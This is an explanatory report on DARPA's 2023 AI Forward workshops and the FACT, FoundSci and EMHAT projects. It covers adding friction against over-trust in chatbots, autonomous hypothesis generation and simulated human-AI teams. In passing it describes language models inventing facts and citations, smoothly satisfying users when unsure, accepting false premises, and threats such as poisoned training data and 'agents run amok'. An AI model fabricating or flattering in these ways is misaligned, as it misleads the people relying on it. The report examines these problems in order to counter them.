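# DARPA's AI Forward: the 2023 workshops on trustworthy AI and the research they led to

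## What was AI Forward, and what came out of its workshops?

AI Forward was an initiative of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. It aimed to find new directions for trustworthy artificial intelligence in national security work. In the summer of 2023, about 200 researchers from companies, universities and government met in two workshops, one online and one in Boston, and wrote papers for the agency describing their ideas. DARPA says those papers helped inform three small research projects: FoundSci, on AI that proposes scientific hypotheses; FACT, on keeping people from trusting a chatbot too readily; and EMHAT, on simulating teams of people and AI systems.

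The United States created DARPA in 1958, while it was still shaken by the launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, described the agency's job as preventing and creating strategic surprises in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a public interview. The agency had $4.1 billion in funding in late 2024, according to DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of slides for prospective applicants. It pays outside teams, which it calls performers, to do the research, and its six technical offices manage the work. The Information Innovation Office (I2O), which ran AI Forward, handled AI, cyber operations, secure software and the reliability of information. Kathleen Fisher directed it in 2023, with Turek as her deputy. In May 2026, the office returned to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques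 Office (DARPA, 2026).

Much of what a DARPA office works on starts with its program managers, who serve fixed terms, design research programs, and choose and oversee the teams. Turek said ideas at DARPA flow very much from the bottom up, with turnover built in because everyone there is "on a clock." To change what DARPA funds, a workshop therefore has to reach the program managers.

DARPA created AI Exploration (AIE) in July 2018 to fund projects that are smaller and faster than its full programs. Under its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), the agency publishes a topic, accepts proposals for at least 30 days and aims to make awards within 90. Each team begins with a feasibility study and may go on to a proof of concept, and the two together should take no more than 18 months. DARPA limits each award to $1 million across both phases, including any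 share of the cost the team pays itself. The agency kept that limit when it reissued the announcement in August 2023, in time for the AI Forward projects. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024), for instance, allots $600,000 to the first nine months and $400,000 to the next nine. An AIE is meant to test whether an area is ready for more investment, so one that ends without a follow-on has not necessarily failed.

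### Why I2O did not want to leave the problem to industry

DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI through AI Next, a campaign that began in 2018. The agency sorts AI into waves. First-wave systems follow rules that people write, and second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from data. Turek put ChatGPT in the second wave. Third-wave systems would combine rules with statistics and understand context well enough to explain their decisions. In the spring of 2023, he had not yet seen a successful example.

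AI Forward succeeded AI Next and focused on trustworthiness. According to DefenseScoop's interview with Turek, *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, the idea predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Bennet (2023), in *DARPA Gears Up for AI Forward Initiative With Summer Workshops*, dates AI Forward's introduction to October 2022. But by the time DARPA was recruiting participants, chatbots were widely discussed, and Turek had to explain why the military could not simply buy what industry was making.

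His answer depended on what happens when the system is wrong. Drafting a document is low-risk, but summarizing a large body of intelligence reports is not. Turek said that language models invented facts and cited scientific papers that nobody had written. In intelligence analysis that "would be fraud," he told Luckenbaugh in *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*. Fisher made a similar complaint in GovCon Wire's *DARPA’s Kathleen Fisher On The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*, adding that researchers had found no lasting way to control the models.

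Turek gave CSIS two further reasons. The government, including the Defense Department, has little data compared with what the leading models train on, which is more or less the whole internet. Companies can also choose to sell AI only for uses where mistakes do little harm, while the military may have to use it in situations an adversary forces on it, including for life-and-death decisions.

The argument about invented citations concerned the models of early 2023 and weakens as models improve. But the argument about stakes applies to later models too, since a firm with millions of ordinary customers has little commercial reason to pay for the last fraction of reliability that a combat decision might need. It is also the argument one would expect a research agency to make to justify its own budget. Turek did acknowledge the technical uncertainty, telling CSIS in 2024 that he had never been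 less certain which approach to AI was the right one.

### What DARPA meant by trustworthy

DARPA defines trustworthy AI as technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people, and meets pressing national security and societal needs ethically. Turek's shorter version was AI "that we can bet our lives on" without being foolish. Neither version sets a threshold for reliability or specifies whose ethics should apply. A researcher considering applying would have learned more from the three research thrusts that accompanied the definition.

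DARPA called the three areas foundational theory, AI engineering and human-AI teaming. Theory would establish what AI can do in principle and the limits of a given system, so that designers know what guardrails it needs. Engineering would make it possible to build systems that work predictably in the real world as well as in the lab. Teaming would produce AI that is a fluent and trustworthy teammate to people of various backgrounds. When it opened applications, DARPA (2023) added that cheaper training and better resistance to attack would matter just as much.

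Turek used bridge building to explain why AI needs theory and engineering. An engineer knows how long a bridge must be and what load it has to carry. She can break the job into smaller problems, look up in the standards which beams will span the gap without bending too far, and trust that the finished bridge will stand. He said AI developers work by trial and error, as if they built a bridge, drove cars and trucks over it, and rebuilt it another way each time it fell, until one stayed up and they could "call it good." They have no theory that would let them divide an intelligent system into parts and predict how the parts will behave together.

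The bridge analogy doesn't apply to human-AI teaming. Unlike drivers crossing a bridge, people who work with an AI system have to judge each time whether to believe its output. A good deal of what the workshops produced concerned how to help them make that judgment well.

### Who got in

DARPA took applications from 24 February to 20 March 2023. Fisher described the selection in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (October 2023), an interview with the agency's own public affairs staff. Applicants set out their background and expertise and said which ideas they thought most important for the future. A panel of government AI experts then judged whether they had shown they could create new ideas, and aimed for a diverse group in each workshop. Turek would not say how many people applied, but he told Luckenbaugh that he expected to accept 25 to 30 percent. For 200 places, that implies about 670 to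 800 applications.

Each workshop was limited to 100 people, the most that KnowInnovation, the firm that facilitated the sessions, said it could productively handle in the time. Many others asked to sit in, but DARPA refused them all because previous experience suggested that passive observers would encourage participants to disengage. The discussions were therefore private, and almost everything outsiders know about them comes from Fisher.

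DARPA does not appear to have published a list of participants, but Arizona State University announced that two of its computer scientists, Paulo Shakarian and Nakul Gopalan, had won places at the Boston meeting. In ASU News' *ASU researcher bridges security and AI* (2023), Shakarian, a former Army officer who had spent three months at DARPA as an adviser, made an argument close to Turek's. He said inspectors can check each component of an airplane for safety during assembly, but engineers can't check a neural network trained end to end this way, because what they establish about one component may no longer hold when they re-evaluate it. Such a network also has no built-in way to enforce a constraint, such as keeping several aircraft apart in shared airspace. Shakarian's own research combines neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach that reasons with explicit rules. This combination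 is roughly what DARPA means by the third wave.

Gopalan's work is closer to human-AI teaming. He teaches robots from human demonstrations and connects words to the objects and actions they stand for. In ASU's longer version of the interview, he said that current systems were still far from efficient at collaborating with people. Both men spoke before the Boston meeting, so the interviews give some idea of whom DARPA selected but not of what anyone argued there. Two people from one university are also too few to test Fisher's account of a broad mix.

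### From 800 ideas to 35

The online workshop ran from 13 to 16 June 2023 and the Boston one from 31 July to 2 August. Fisher opened the Boston meeting with framing remarks. In a podcast interview that December, quoted in The Cipher Brief's column *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation*, she recalled telling the workshops that AI was making possible many applications with consequences for national security, from routine paperwork to faster intelligence reports.

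The first aim was to collect as many ideas as possible. Participants answered prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes and put them on a wall, and the organizers grouped similar notes. Small teams then picked a few ideas and asked what each would take, what might make it possible and what might rule it out. DARPA assigned some people to examine whether an idea could work and how to improve it. Over successive rounds, the teams went deeper into the ideas that enough people still wanted to work on.

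Fisher estimated that this process began with about 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, and ended with 35. At the end of each workshop, participants wrote three-page white papers and recorded ten-minute videos.

An idea stayed in consideration if it kept a critical mass of people interested, and a meeting of three or four days left no time to test any of them. The 35 remaining ideas are best read as what a hand-picked group found most worth pursuing that summer, not as evidence that any of them would work.

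### What the participants favored

Fisher reported that human-AI alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it, was one of the three most popular technical themes. On this theme, participants discussed systems that are aware of a person's intentions and ways for AI to characterize intent formally, which presumably means stating a goal precisely enough for a machine to reason about it. Turek had raised the same problem in the spring, when he told DefenseScoop that a system without context can misunderstand its goal and pursue it in ways that cause side effects.

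Another of the three was how to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity. This is close to a precondition for alignment, because it is hard to make a system follow a norm that no one has been able to describe.

The remaining theme was how to detect and defend against the "weaponization of values." Fisher did not define the phrase, but it most likely means that an adversary learns what a group cares about and uses it to manipulate them. That would fit I2O's other concerns. The office's 2024 slides described adversaries who target groups' beliefs and attitudes through social media, and Chinese propaganda that uses audience surveys and online behavior to match each message to its target. The phrase could also cover attacks on the values that developers build into an AI system, such as turning its helpfulness against its users. Another popular theme, how to detect,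 mitigate and anticipate AI-enabled attacks, overlaps with both readings.

Fisher also gave examples of specific ideas, and these were more concrete than the themes:

- Add friction to human-machine teamwork, so that people think carefully about what an AI tells them and its confident tone does not lull them.
- Find better ways to evaluate AI systems, so that trust in them means something.
- Use dialogue to work with cyber-physical systems, such as robots, in unpredictable surroundings.
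- Give AI systems the ability to reason about their own strengths and weaknesses, which researchers call metacognition. Fisher paired this with composition, the building of systems from parts.
- Deploy a federation of systems with different abilities in place of one monolithic system.
- Build AI that needs fewer resources, so that it can run "on the edge," on equipment in the field and away from large data centers.
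- Speed up the pace of science.

The list covers DARPA's three thrusts unevenly. Nearly all the most popular themes concern people, specifically their intentions, their values, and the ways an enemy might exploit them. Composition and federation come nearest to Turek's bridge, and better evaluation would help there too, but Fisher mentioned these as examples and did not rank them among the top themes. Foundational theory barely features. That may reflect who attended, or the format, since the sentence "Wouldn't it be great if" is much easier to finish with a new capability than with a theorem.

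The themes also came partly from DARPA, which had published its thrusts months earlier and chosen participants partly for the ideas in their applications. In the December podcast, Fisher listed over-trust, the problem that friction is meant to solve, among the threats from AI, along with biased systems, poisoned training data and what she called "agents run amok." People outside DARPA can't tell how much the workshops gave it new ideas rather than adding detail to ones it already had.

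### What DARPA did with the papers

A third meeting followed, which DARPA had not mentioned when it invited applications. Fisher called it a "bridging workshop." The online and Boston groups talked to each other there for the first time, and by her account they produced about as many papers and videos again. She did not give a date, and DARPA's pages on AI Forward describe only two workshops.

DARPA gave the papers to all of its program managers, including those outside I2O. Fisher expected them to use the papers when developing new programs. That is plausible because, by her estimate, about 70 percent of DARPA's programs involve AI in some way, but such influence is hard to trace.

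The AIEs were the more definite result. DARPA had planned to launch two, but in October 2023 Fisher said it was on track to launch three and would announce them before the end of the year. It announced FoundSci and FACT on that schedule and published the notice for EMHAT on 3 January 2024. FACT clearly matches Fisher's example of friction, and FoundSci her example of the pace of science. EMHAT matches none of her examples, but it falls squarely within the human-AI teaming thrust. None of the three addressed the weaponization of values, although the topic was popular in the workshops.

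In the October interview, Fisher called the format of AI Forward "wildly successful" and said DARPA should seriously consider using it again, particularly in fields that change as fast as AI. She said participants had found the workshops engaging and valued the relationships they made. Fisher was judging an event she had organized, in an interview with her agency's press staff, before work had begun on any of the resulting projects. DARPA does not seem to have released the participants' feedback or the white papers, so nobody outside the agency can compare the 35 ideas with the three it funded.

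## How did FACT try to stop people from trusting AI too much?

Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) took up the workshop idea of adding friction through deliberate questions, pauses or stated assumptions. DARPA announced the project in November 2023 as an AIE. The agency wanted software that could detect when a conversation should slow down and then slow it in a way that helped the person decide.

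Companies have an incentive to make language models easy to use, and people who meet no resistance may accept the output uncritically, according to DARPA's project page, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*. In Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*, Malihe Alikhani, a computer scientist whose team received FACT funding, said that people show uncertainty in their words, tone and faces, whereas language models aim to satisfy the user and answer just as smoothly when they are unsure. The models also tend to accept false premises because they can't track what the other party believes or check whether it is true, according to Krishnaswamy (2024) in *DARPA FACT AIE Award*.

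### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted algorithms that would do three things:

- Track what each side assumes, believes and intends, using the history of the dialogue.
- Assess the consequences of possible actions and the level of accountability for a response.
- Reveal hidden costs and assumptions to the user, prompt critical analysis, and propose a change of course where needed.

Suppose an officer asks an assistant for the fastest route for a supply convoy. The system would identify the officer's assumption that a certain bridge is open, work out that a closure would strand the convoy, and ask about the bridge before recommending the route.

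DARPA's own sample questions are more general, such as "Have you explored other options?" and "What about this possibility?" The machine might also list its assumptions and ask whether they are valid. In the solicitation, which The Cipher Brief quoted, DARPA compared this to playing devil's advocate, where one party points out defects in the other's position and suggests alternatives.

*Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2023) named Matthew Marge as program manager. It reported that teams would spend the second phase evaluating a proof of concept in detail in a military application, possibly robotics, reconnaissance or mission planning.

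### When an interruption is worth the delay

DARPA noted that no existing system could identify when and how to add friction. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as DARPA's method, makes clear what such a system would need to know. It should interrupt when:

chance of error × chance the user then catches it × cost of the error > cost of the delay

Suppose users catch half of the errors after a prompt, an error does 100 units of harm, and a delay does 2. If the chance of error is 10 percent, interrupting prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm, which is more than 2, so the system should interrupt. If the chance is 2 percent, interrupting prevents only 1 unit, so the system should not interrupt. The break-even point is a 4 percent chance of error.

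The share of errors that users catch matters as much as the error rate. If users become so accustomed to the prompts that they catch only a tenth of the errors, interrupting them at a 10 percent chance of error is worth 1 and is no longer worthwhile. A useful system therefore needs a good estimate of its own mistakes and prompts that people keep taking seriously.

### Who did the research

Papers and project pages identify at least three FACT teams. Alikhani's project, BECAREFUL, brought together Northeastern University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Southern California (USC). Nikhil Krishnaswamy of Colorado State University led TRACE, a collaboration with Brandeis University, and announced its award on 23 February 2024. Jonathan May of USC's Information Sciences Institute led a team with the University of Maryland and the University of Sydney. Except where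 noted, the papers discussed below credit FACT in their acknowledgments.

### Experiments with simulated users and recorded conversations

Alikhani's team began by classifying utterances that can slow a conversation. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) defined positive friction as an intentional move that slows an interaction to get a better long-term result, and distinguished five kinds: revealing an assumption, pausing to reflect, repeating oneself for emphasis, giving more detail than requested, and probing with a question. People had trouble telling these kinds apart. When engineering students labeled the same dialogues, their agreement peaked at about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

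The team then used a language model to play the customer of a booking assistant. Without friction, the assistant met all the customer's requirements in 56.4 percent of conversations. When it revealed assumptions, asked probing questions and gave extra detail, the rate rose to 62.8 percent. More than half the turns now contained friction, but conversations still averaged 4.8 turns.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, probing alone raised the success rate from 51.5 to 59.0 percent and cut the agent's physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1. But using all three kinds of friction lowered the success rate to 46.1 percent. İnan and colleagues suspect that the agent used up too many of its limited steps talking.

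The machine made these gains because it learned more about what the user wanted. The simulated user had fixed goals and answered questions about them, so the experiments could not show whether friction makes a trusting person more careful.

In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the chance of error. A booking assistant keeps a running record of the request in slots, such as "attraction type: park" and "attraction area: center." If it misses "center," it may recommend a park across town, and a trusting user may accept the suggestion. It is hard to get a language model's confidence in a slot it has left out, so the team attached a small classifier to the model, which they call an accountability head. It uses the model's internal encoding of the conversation to estimate the probability that each possible slot belongs in the record.

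In the paper's example, the model left out the area, but the classifier gave that slot a probability of 0.81, which marked it as a likely omission. A slot in the record with a very low probability is probably a mistake. On the main dataset, the system removed slots below 0.1 and added missing ones at 0.5 or above. The training loss combined the usual penalty for wrong text with a smaller penalty for wrong slot probabilities, which also made the model's first draft of the record more accurate.

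Dey and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two public datasets. MultiWOZ has about 10,400 conversations on topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants, and Snips has about 14,500 single requests. On MultiWOZ, an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3.1 had a completely correct record after 64.3 percent of turns. The classifier raised this to 67.1 percent, and letting the system correct the errors it detected raised it to 70.5 percent. Scores on Snips rose by only about one percentage point, since the models already scored above 90 percent.

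The researchers also added friction by having the system ask a simulated user to confirm each suspected error. That brought Llama to 70.8 percent, only 0.3 points better than self-correction. Dey and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because a real cooperative user would probably be better at spotting errors. But users who trust the system too much, the people FACT was meant to help, may confirm whatever it proposes. There is also little reason to take up a user's time when the system can fix a mistake almost as well alone.

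Krishnaswamy's team studied groups working on a shared task. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to step in when collaborators hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task. The model is meant to prompt them to re-examine the evidence without giving them the solution. People rarely intervene this way, with only about 3.5 interventions per group in a dataset of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle with cards. So the researchers had GPT-4o write and score candidate interventions, which produced about 125,000 training pairs, each with a better and a worse option.

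For each pair, training minimizes (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))². ΔR measures how far the model shifts from its starting point toward the better intervention when given a written description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same shift when the model is given only the dialogue, and β sets the scale. The model thus learns to prefer good interventions in general and to fit them to the particular disagreement.

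GPT-4o also judged the interventions. On the card puzzle, it rated the new model's interventions above a baseline's 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for the best standard method. On transcripts of real groups working out the weights of colored blocks, the figures were 90.9 and 89.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Using the same model to write the training data and judge the results risks bias, though the team had people check 100 of the pairs, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's rankings. Nath and colleagues did not determine how real groups would respond to the interventions.

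An intervention can also be wrong. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) give the example of four cards, U, S, 8 and 9, and the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Testing the rule means turning over U and 9. A partner's suggestion to turn over 8 sounds reasonable but is mistaken, since the rule allows anything behind an even number. They proved that AI collaborators trained by standard methods generally don't handle such advice optimally and also tend to ignore helpful advice. Their alternative training method did better in simulated groups.

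Two other papers used records of human conversation. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) represented beliefs and claims as lists of numbers and measured a person's resistance to a claim by how poorly it matched their beliefs. In transcripts from four of the block-weighing groups, the measure helped predict how people's beliefs changed. The work is relevant to DARPA's request for systems that track assumptions.

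*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Maryland lists on its FACT project page, presents a method for detecting lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The method uses CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, to estimate how attractive an offer would be if it were honest, how much the player making it would gain by breaking the promise, and how much the recipient would lose. A classifier combines these estimates with the wording of the message to judge whether the offer is a lie.

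The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. Of the messages it flagged, 95 percent were lies. When they asked a language model directly, it flagged nearly half of all messages. Fewer false alarms should make a warning easier to take seriously, but the 95 percent figure does not measure how many lies the classifier missed. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed using the classifier to trigger friction but did not test whether a warning would change a player's decision.

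### Experiments with real people

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) provides the best evidence on over-trust. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions (30 people per condition), and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients (20 doctors per condition).

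Both high and low trust led doctors to make mistakes. When doctors trusted the AI highly, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Making every doctor more skeptical would therefore have led them to reject more correct diagnoses as well as more wrong ones.

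The researchers gave participants reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when a participant's trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent. A plain ten-second wait before the final decision also reduced over-reliance, though the researchers tested it only on science questions. Showing distrustful users an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds did not help.

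Another experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model and adapted its explanations to the user's trust. When trust was high, participants who had at first disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it 42.4 percent of the time with adapted explanations, compared with 56.4 percent without them. The groups were small and consisted of paid online participants, but the experiment tested real people rather than simulated users.

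The University of Maryland's project page also summarizes a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, though FACT may not have funded it because it appeared so soon after the awards. Language models' explanations helped people check factual claims faster, but people trusted wrong explanations too much. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, but worked no better than showing them the retrieved evidence. For factual questions, a link to a good source may therefore help people as much as a challenge to the AI's answer.

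May's team observed people taking advice in 12 live games of Diplomacy with 41 human players, described in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024). Each turn, some of the players received suggestions from CICERO. Novices accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves and veterans 6.4 percent. Players who received advice on both moves and messages tended to gain more points.

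Gu and colleagues concluded that novices did not follow the advice blindly. But CICERO also played in the 12 games and won eight, so the veterans may have trusted it too little. The system made new suggestions each time a player sent a message, which probably lowered the acceptance rates. The study measured reliance on AI but did not test whether friction could change it.

### Would people learn to click through it?

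Friction takes time, and people may learn to dismiss it as they dismiss cookie notices. The evidence on time varies by task. Friction did not lengthen the simulated booking conversations, but too much of it made the household agent fail.

Outside FACT, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations and found friction in 49.7 percent of them. The friction was productive mainly in high-stakes, nonroutine tasks. This fits DARPA's plan to slow conversations down when the stakes are high, although the study counted anything that impeded the user as friction, including accidental breakdowns.

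Srinivasan and Thomason found that counter-explanations helped less when every recommendation came with one. When the AI was overconfident, participants who trusted it highly did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The researchers suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. If so, this happened within 30 problems.

The researchers' main reply is to use friction sparingly. Nath and colleagues suggest letting the AI intervene only when a separate planning system flags the task as at risk, or limiting how often it can intervene. İnan and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of friction to each user's preferences. That could fail to reduce excessive trust, because the people who trust an AI most may also want the fewest interruptions.

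Intervening only when trust is too high requires knowing how much the person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring this from earlier interactions, but none scored above about 0.5 out of 1 at detecting moments of high or low trust. Their successful experiments instead asked participants to rate their trust after every problem, which is itself an interruption. None of these experiments tracked people over weeks of ordinary use, so it is not known whether well-timed friction keeps working.

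### Has FACT ended?

FACT has almost certainly ended. Krishnaswamy announced the TRACE award in February 2024, and the 18 months allowed for an AIE would have run out in about August 2025. Papers continued to appear afterward. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), on how people with different pieces of information build a shared understanding, lists FACT among its funders.

As of June 2026, DARPA's FACT page listed no end date, results or evaluation, and DARPA does not appear to have published an evaluation elsewhere. The plan called for a detailed test in a military application, but the teams' published experiments involve bookings, household chores, science questions, synthetic patients, puzzles and a board game. If any team completed the military test, the results do not seem to be public.

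## What did FoundSci and EMHAT set out to test?

DARPA designed Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci) to speed people up, unlike FACT, which was meant to slow them down. FoundSci was meant to show whether an AI system could come up with scientific hypotheses worth testing. Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) asked whether researchers could evaluate an AI teammate by having it work with simulated people. Both were AIEs, like FACT.

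### Why FoundSci began with a model's assumptions

Any system that learns from examples needs assumptions, called inductive biases, to generalize beyond them. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Laboratories could test only a tiny fraction of these, so a model that designs proteins needs assumptions about which chains are plausible. DARPA's example was the electrochemical properties of valid proteins. A designer might build in the fact that like charges repel, so that the model avoids chains that would push themselves apart.

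DARPA considered these hand-built assumptions a main reason that AI could not generate novel hypotheses. Experts had to work them out for each scientific field, which took time and limited what the system could propose. For example, a rule that is slightly too strict would exclude unusual proteins as well as impossible ones. The agency wanted a system that would identify the relevant biases by itself, or discover them from an existing theory or method.

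DARPA asked for skepticism as well as creativity because a system that chooses its own assumptions can choose bad ones. For example, if nearly all the proteins in its data come from organisms that live at moderate temperatures, it may treat a feature of those organisms as a law of chemistry.

### How the "autonomous scientist" was supposed to work

DARPA called the system it had in mind an "autonomous scientist." Its work would form a loop:

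1. Gather what a field knows into a knowledge base, for instance by reading the literature.
2. Estimate how uncertain each part of that knowledge is.
3. Propose hypotheses, and experiments to test them, where the uncertainty matters.
4. Revise the hypotheses and the knowledge base in light of the results, and start again.

Every later step depends on the estimate of uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory can make only one of two candidate proteins, and the system assigns a 95 percent chance that the first will fold properly and a 50 percent chance that the second will. By the standard measure in information theory, testing the first would yield 0.29 bits of information on average, and testing the second would yield 1 bit, more than three times as much. DARPA did not prescribe this measure, but any method of this kind needs accurate confidence estimates. A system that assigns 95 percent confidence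 to claims that are right only half the time will pass over the experiments that would correct its errors.

In an interview carried by Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez said DARPA was trying to "replicate the success that we've seen for automatic code generation." Software engineers already had tools from OpenAI and Microsoft that wrote code, and he wanted scientists to have a tool that produced useful hypotheses. He described it as an aid to scientists, not a replacement. If it worked, he hoped to see it in the Air Force and Navy research laboratories, and he imagined that every scientist would someday have an "autonomous co-scientist."

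The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can run generated code and often see within seconds whether it fails, whereas a hypothesis about a new material may take months of laboratory work to check. Protein folding, the domain Velasquez cited in the solicitation, partly avoids this difficulty because researchers can compare a predicted shape with structures they already know. Climate modeling and materials discovery, two other suggested uses, offer slower feedback. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* later presented The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete research papers. Its developers faced the same constraint and concentrated on machine learning because experiments in that field usually run entirely on a computer.

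DARPA also set numerical targets for the final product. According to Washington Technology's *Inside DARPA’s search for an 'autonomous scientist' to support its researchers*, it was supposed to be "at least 10X better in scalability," meaning the size of the problems and datasets it could handle, and to improve as much in time efficiency. These targets measure throughput, so a system could meet them while producing bad hypotheses. A team would have needed a separate test of whether its hypotheses were new and held up.

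### FoundSci's results and its premise

DARPA posted the FoundSci notice on 1 November 2023, with responses due by 30 November, according to Granted AI's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci)*, a copy of the government listing. The agency now lists the project as complete but names no funded teams and reports no results. Searches of the web and research databases found no paper or award that credits FoundSci. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any team built the full loop or came near the tenfold target.

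DARPA's premise is out of date, because AI systems can now generate novel hypotheses, and some have survived testing. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on Gemini 2.0, proposes hypotheses to fit a research goal that an expert describes in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, available by May 2026, reports testable hypotheses across several scientific and biomedical fields, some with experimental support.

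*Kosmos* (2025) describes an Edison Scientific system that comes even closer to DARPA's loop. Given an open-ended objective and a dataset, Kosmos alternates between analyzing data, searching the literature and generating hypotheses for up to 12 hours. Its agents share information through a structured model of the problem, which helps them stay coherent over long runs. Its developers say four of its discoveries add something new to the scientific literature. Three more matched findings in other researchers' manuscripts, which Kosmos did not consult while it ran. Collaborating scientists reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested.

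These systems got around the obstacle that worried DARPA in 2023 by starting from general-purpose language models, which have learned a great deal of background knowledge from text. Nobody has to encode the chemistry of proteins before asking about proteins. The models still have inductive biases, but experts in each field no longer have to supply them.

DARPA's request for skepticism is a separate requirement, because a system can reach a correct result without questioning its assumptions. Researchers still disagree about how well AI does this, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) states its criticism in its title. If that criticism is right, AI has met FoundSci's goal of producing novel hypotheses before its goal of an AI scientist that can recognize when its own assumptions may be wrong.

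### Why EMHAT turned to simulated people

Researchers have studied human teams for more than a century. They have made much less progress in evaluating teams that include machines, according to DARPA's project page, *EMHAT*. DARPA says this is partly because people have usually thought of a machine as a calculator or a reference book rather than a teammate.

Real teams are also hard to study. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) cites limited access, high costs, unpredictable field conditions and ethical limits on what researchers may observe. Researchers also can't realistically test what would have happened under other conditions. A team that has completed a mission with one AI assistant can't repeat it afresh with another, because it already knows the map.

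The number of possible combinations makes the problem worse. An experiment that varied three traits of the person and two of the AI, each set to high or low, would have 32 conditions. At 20 sessions per condition, researchers would have to run 640 sessions, and they might have to start again when a new version of the AI came out. In practice, they test a few conditions on whichever volunteers they can recruit.

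DARPA wanted EMHAT teams to build computational stand-ins, which it likened to digital twins, for many kinds of human teammate. It listed generative AI, AI-assembled knowledge bases, and expert feedback as the components. Its public description does not explain how these fit together, but the knowledge base would probably supply what an Army medic, for example, knows about the job. A generative model would turn that knowledge into speech and action, and experts would point out where the medic behaved implausibly. Changing the medic's description from cautious to impulsive, or from novice to veteran, would then produce another teammate with little extra work.

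The simulated people would work with AI systems on tasks that resembled military operations, and researchers would measure two things:

- **Task completion against a baseline.** If people finish 60 of 100 missions without the AI and 72 with it, the AI has raised the completion rate by 20 percent. DARPA's description leaves open what the baseline should be.
- **Adaptation by the AI.** This is how the AI changes its behavior in response to what the simulated person does, whether explicit or implicit. A medic who reports running out of supplies gives an explicit signal. One who stops answering messages gives an implicit one, and a good teammate should react to both.

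Both measures are reliable only if the simulated people behave realistically. If the medic always cooperates, the completion rate will be too high. If the medic announces every intention, researchers won't learn how the AI responds when a person says nothing.

### Do simulated teammates behave like real ones?

Bennet (2024) reported in *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* that DARPA might make several EMHAT awards. The agency's page lists no teams, results or completion notice, although the work would have ended around October 2025 on the AIE timetable.

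Two papers by one group very probably came out of EMHAT. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) has EMHAT's full name as its title and credits two DARPA contracts. A paper by Almutairi and colleagues credits the same two contracts. Neither paper names EMHAT as its funder, so the connection is an inference. The researchers came from the company Aptima, Arizona State University, the University of Notre Dame, and William & Mary.

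Both papers compared simulated people with real ones from an earlier DARPA program, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). In ASIST's experiments, teams of three people carried out search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft while AI agents advised them.

Nguyen and colleagues first looked for signs of trust in the real teams' messages. In this exploratory analysis, expressions of joy correlated with greater trust in the AI's recommendations, and sadness with less. The researchers then had five language models simulate the teams' conversations, using three increasingly detailed prompts. The simplest described the mission and each person's role. The second added chat logs from a successful human mission, and the third also described how well that mission had gone. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt 20 times, producing 300 conversations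 of 100 turns each.

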